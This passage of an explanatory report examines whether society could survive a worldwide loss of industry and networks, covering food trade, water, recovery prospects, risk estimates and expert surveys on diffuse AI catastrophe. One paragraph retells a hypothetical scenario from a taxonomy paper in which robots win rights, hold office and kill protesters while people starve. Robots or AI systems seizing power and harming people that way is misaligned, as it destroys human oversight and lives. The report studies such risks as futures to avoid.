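African farms depend least on industry, but the continent has the smallest stocks, so people there could be among the first to go hungry. One solution in the study is to move 280 million people from Europe and 160 million from Africa, mostly to North America, in ships converted to sail. Cole and colleagues think that fishing, extra farmland and food extracted from crop residues would probably make this unnecessary. They consider only what is technically possible, not economics or politics. A government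 with enough food for its own citizens might refuse to export food or admit millions of migrants.

Food trade could break down quickly. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, describe the trading system as resilient to minor disruptions but vulnerable to major ones. Moersdorf and colleagues warn that countries may ban exports because they fear others will, which could cause hunger even when there is enough food.

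The length of the failure matters as much as its extent. Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, built a model that links electricity, fuel, the internet, transport and workers, and checked it against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. They then simulated a cyberattack that severely damaged the US grid. If recovery took weeks or months, people would eat much less, but there would probably be enough calories for everyone if people shared the food fairly. If the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere disabled most of the continental grid for a year, it could cause famine.

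These studies consider solar storms, nuclear weapons, attacks and extreme pandemics, but not accidents in connected software. A solar storm can destroy large transformers, which take 12 to 24 months to make, whereas faulty software usually leaves them intact. For a software failure to last a year, something else would have to prevent recovery, such as damage to equipment or the loss of the people who could restart the systems.

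Research on other disasters shows that survival depends heavily on what remains intact. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers the reverse case, in which farming stops everywhere but factories and power stations are undamaged. It examines the United States, where large food stocks would allow more time to expand production of alternative foods. That plan relies on industry and Cole's relies on farmland, so a war that darkened the sky and destroyed the grid would weaken both. ALLFED has begun to study that combination.

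### Water, heating and medicine

People in cities would need water long before they ran out of food. In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) describe simple measures for the first days, such as filling baths and other containers while water towers still hold water, then treating the water with bleach or boiling it. Later, many people would have to move closer to rivers, wells and farms.

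Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* that nearly everyone's non-food needs could be met in the short and medium term. They discuss water treatment, heating, sailing ships and inland transport without industry. ALLFED has since reported that a household oven can be converted into a wood-burning stove, and has studied using modified cars to generate electricity for critical services from wood gas.

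Medicine is harder to improvise, so people who need insulin or dialysis would die within days or weeks without treatment. Infections would kill more people as antibiotics ran out and sewage contaminated the water. Millions could die. But humanity lived without modern medicine for nearly all of its history, so losing it would not by itself threaten the species.

All these measures depend on people hearing about them after the internet and telephones have failed. Denkenberger and colleagues propose ten large shortwave radio stations and 4,000 smaller receivers with backup power, at a cost of about $5 million. They estimate that 80 per cent of the world's population could reach a receiver within a day without motor transport. The receivers could print instructions for making safe water and building farm tools. The network would also help crews coordinate repairs, so it would address several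 of the five conditions.

### Whether survivors would rebuild

In a 2020 essay on whether the collapse of civilisation would lead directly to extinction, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez thought extinction was unlikely even if a disaster killed 99.99 per cent of people, leaving about 800,000. Survivors could live on supplies left behind while they learned to produce food. For example, if there was enough stored food to feed everyone for four months and 90 per cent of people died at once, it would feed the survivors for more than three years, provided that it didn't spoil and they could reach it.

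Rodriguez's essay is mainly about survival, while Haydn Belfield's *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023) also covers recovery. History gives some reason for optimism about the early stages of recovery. Moersdorf and colleagues note that farming developed separately in several cultures, so it did not depend on a single lucky discovery. Industrialisation is a weaker precedent because it began in one region and spread from there. However, survivors would know that it was possible, and they would have books, tools and refined metal that earlier inventors lacked.

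Denkenberger and colleagues also think that losing industry would be unlikely to cause extinction directly, but they give several reasons why civilisation might not recover:

- **Fuel and minerals.** People have already used the coal, oil and ores that were easiest to reach. Survivors could recover metals from landfills and ruined buildings, but not burnt fuel. They would have to rely more on wood, water power and whatever coal they could still mine.
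- **Climate.** Farming developed during about 10,000 years of unusually stable climate, which may not continue.
- **Knowledge.** Technical records could disappear, along with the people who understood them. Some small farms still use traditional methods and could teach others, but how much food inexperienced people could grow by hand is an open question.
- **Further disasters.** A supervolcano or an asteroid could kill a small, scattered population that had survived the first catastrophe.

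The last danger grows the longer recovery takes, so slow recovery is dangerous even if nothing makes recovery impossible. If such a disaster had a one-in-100,000 chance each year, it would add about 1 per cent to the risk over 1,000 years without industry, and nearly 10 per cent over 10,000 years.

Industry might also be hard to restart one part at a time. An ALLFED study found that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could destroy 3 per cent of the world's industrial infrastructure but reduce industrial output by as much as 25 per cent, because factories depend on one another's products. However, survivors could begin with simpler machines that don't need today's supply chains, as people did in the nineteenth century.

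None of these obstacles clearly rules out recovery, and several might only delay it. Nobody has observed a worldwide industrial collapse, so the evidence can't establish whether the chance of never recovering is closer to 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

### An attempt to calculate the loss

To compare spending on preparation with spending on AI safety, Denkenberger and colleagues estimated the chance that the world loses its industry and the share of humanity's long-term potential that this would destroy. One version of their model uses a poll of people at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. The other uses figures from Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the paper.

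| | Version with the poll | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly chance of losing industry worldwide | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Range for that chance | 0.01% to 1% | 0.05% to 0.15% |
| Average share of long-term potential lost if it happens | 16% | 7% |

Multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of roughly 5 per cent of humanity's potential over a century in the first version and 0.6 per cent in the second. These figures cover solar storms, nuclear weapons and pandemics as well as attacks on computers, so they are far too broad as estimates of diffuse risk. Denkenberger and colleagues knew of no quantitative estimate for a coordinated cyberattack or a loss of the internet.

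The 16 per cent average also depends heavily on how the researchers recorded the answers. People in the poll chose from ranges, and half chose the highest, 10 to 100 per cent. The researchers counted each of these answers as 30 per cent. The average would have been about 6 per cent if they had counted them as 10 per cent, and about 51 per cent if they had counted them as 100 per cent.

### Whether a network could outlast the people who maintain it

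Power stations need fuel, spare parts and repair crews. A network that harmed people on a large scale would lose the workers who keep it running and then stop. Denkenberger and colleagues describe how this might happen in a severe pandemic. As staff fall ill or stay at home, small blackouts go unrepaired for weeks. Electricity supply and demand then drift out of balance, power stations shut down automatically, and there are too few people to restart them.

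This dependence creates a feedback loop that limits the harm. It is a good argument against stories in which factories keep expanding while people starve, because today's factories would run short of workers, fuel and parts long before the last person died. It also gives workers the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

It does not help much with the collapse pathway, in which the harm comes from the network stopping. People rely on the network for water and food and also repair it, so the loss of either can bring down the other. If a blackout drives workers out of a city to look for food, the next repair takes longer, as in the repair-backlog example.

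The argument also applies only to the people whom the network needs. If a country of 50 million needed a million workers to run its infrastructure, the infrastructure could keep running while failing most of the other people, as long as the workers and their families had enough to eat. A network can also do lasting damage before it stops; for example, a factory with a year's supply of parts could poison a river for a year.

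Automation weakens the argument gradually, then suddenly once machines can do every job on site. If a grid needs 20 kinds of work and machines do 19 of them, it still stops when nobody does the last one. But it needs fewer people, and its owner can more easily pay or protect them. Once machines can do all 20, the grid needs nobody on site. It still depends on people elsewhere unless machines also run the mines, chip factories and transport that supply its parts.

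In 2026, this upkeep is far more automated for software than for physical equipment. AI models find flaws in programs and write fixes, yet Bank of America still assigned 4,000 employees and contractors to patching. Physical failures that year also involved manual work, such as the bolts that someone apparently failed to tighten properly in Virginia and the router that a contractor installed in Arkansas. Drones can inspect power lines, and robots have long done repetitive factory work, but replacing a burnt-out transformer or repairing a flooded substation still takes a human crew. No national grid can run for long without people, so for now the argument holds against scenarios in which a network keeps running after it has killed most of humanity.

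*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a hypothetical future in which an automated economy stops feeding most people. Language models handle much business correspondence by 2026, humanoid robots become common from 2027, and by 2030 robots are replacing people in almost all remaining work. Robots also gain legal rights and become the main buyers of goods. Covering farmland with solar panels then becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people starve although nobody set out to kill them.

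Critch and Tsimerman present this story as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast. In the story, people lose their leverage as workers, customers and voters within a few years, which would require robot production to grow extremely fast. The robots argue for their rights, hold office and kill protesters, so they are agents even though they do not plan to exterminate humanity. It would be much harder for a network of simpler machines to operate without people.

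### Surveys of experts

In a survey published in 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. They received 75 responses. The scenarios were a takeover by a superintelligence, the two halves of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, war, misuse and "other".

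"Other" received the highest median, 20 per cent. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin examined the answers under that heading and found descriptions of failures between automated systems, unintended effects of automating infrastructure, and a gradual erosion of values. So some experts were thinking of diffuse risks. The experts disagreed substantially about which scenarios were most likely, and their median confidence in their own answers was only 2 out of 7.

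The 20 per cent is a share of the probability of any existential catastrophe from AI, and it covers everything that people put under "other", not only catastrophes from networks. If that probability were 10 per cent, the whole "other" category would account for 2 per cent, and if it were 1 per cent, the category would account for 0.2 per cent.

Martin's own ratings are less alarming. He groups cascading infrastructure failures with other kinds of social decay and rates them as highly plausible but only low to moderate in severity. Apart from the spread of dangerous weapons, he sees "no obvious path to existential catastrophe". He describes his ratings as initial intuitions.

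Surveys like these are weak evidence. People who work on AI safety are more likely than others to think the danger is serious, and the choice of scenarios affects how respondents divide the probability among them. The 2021 survey also predates today's AI agents. A larger and more recent sample, such as the 272 specialists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is less affected by a few unusual answers, but none of its respondents has experienced an existential catastrophe. Weather forecasters improve because they find out the next day whether they were right. Infrastructure experts could get similar feedback if surveys asked them about the earlier conditions, such as how many days a power station could run without staff or how long a country would take to replace 100 transformers.
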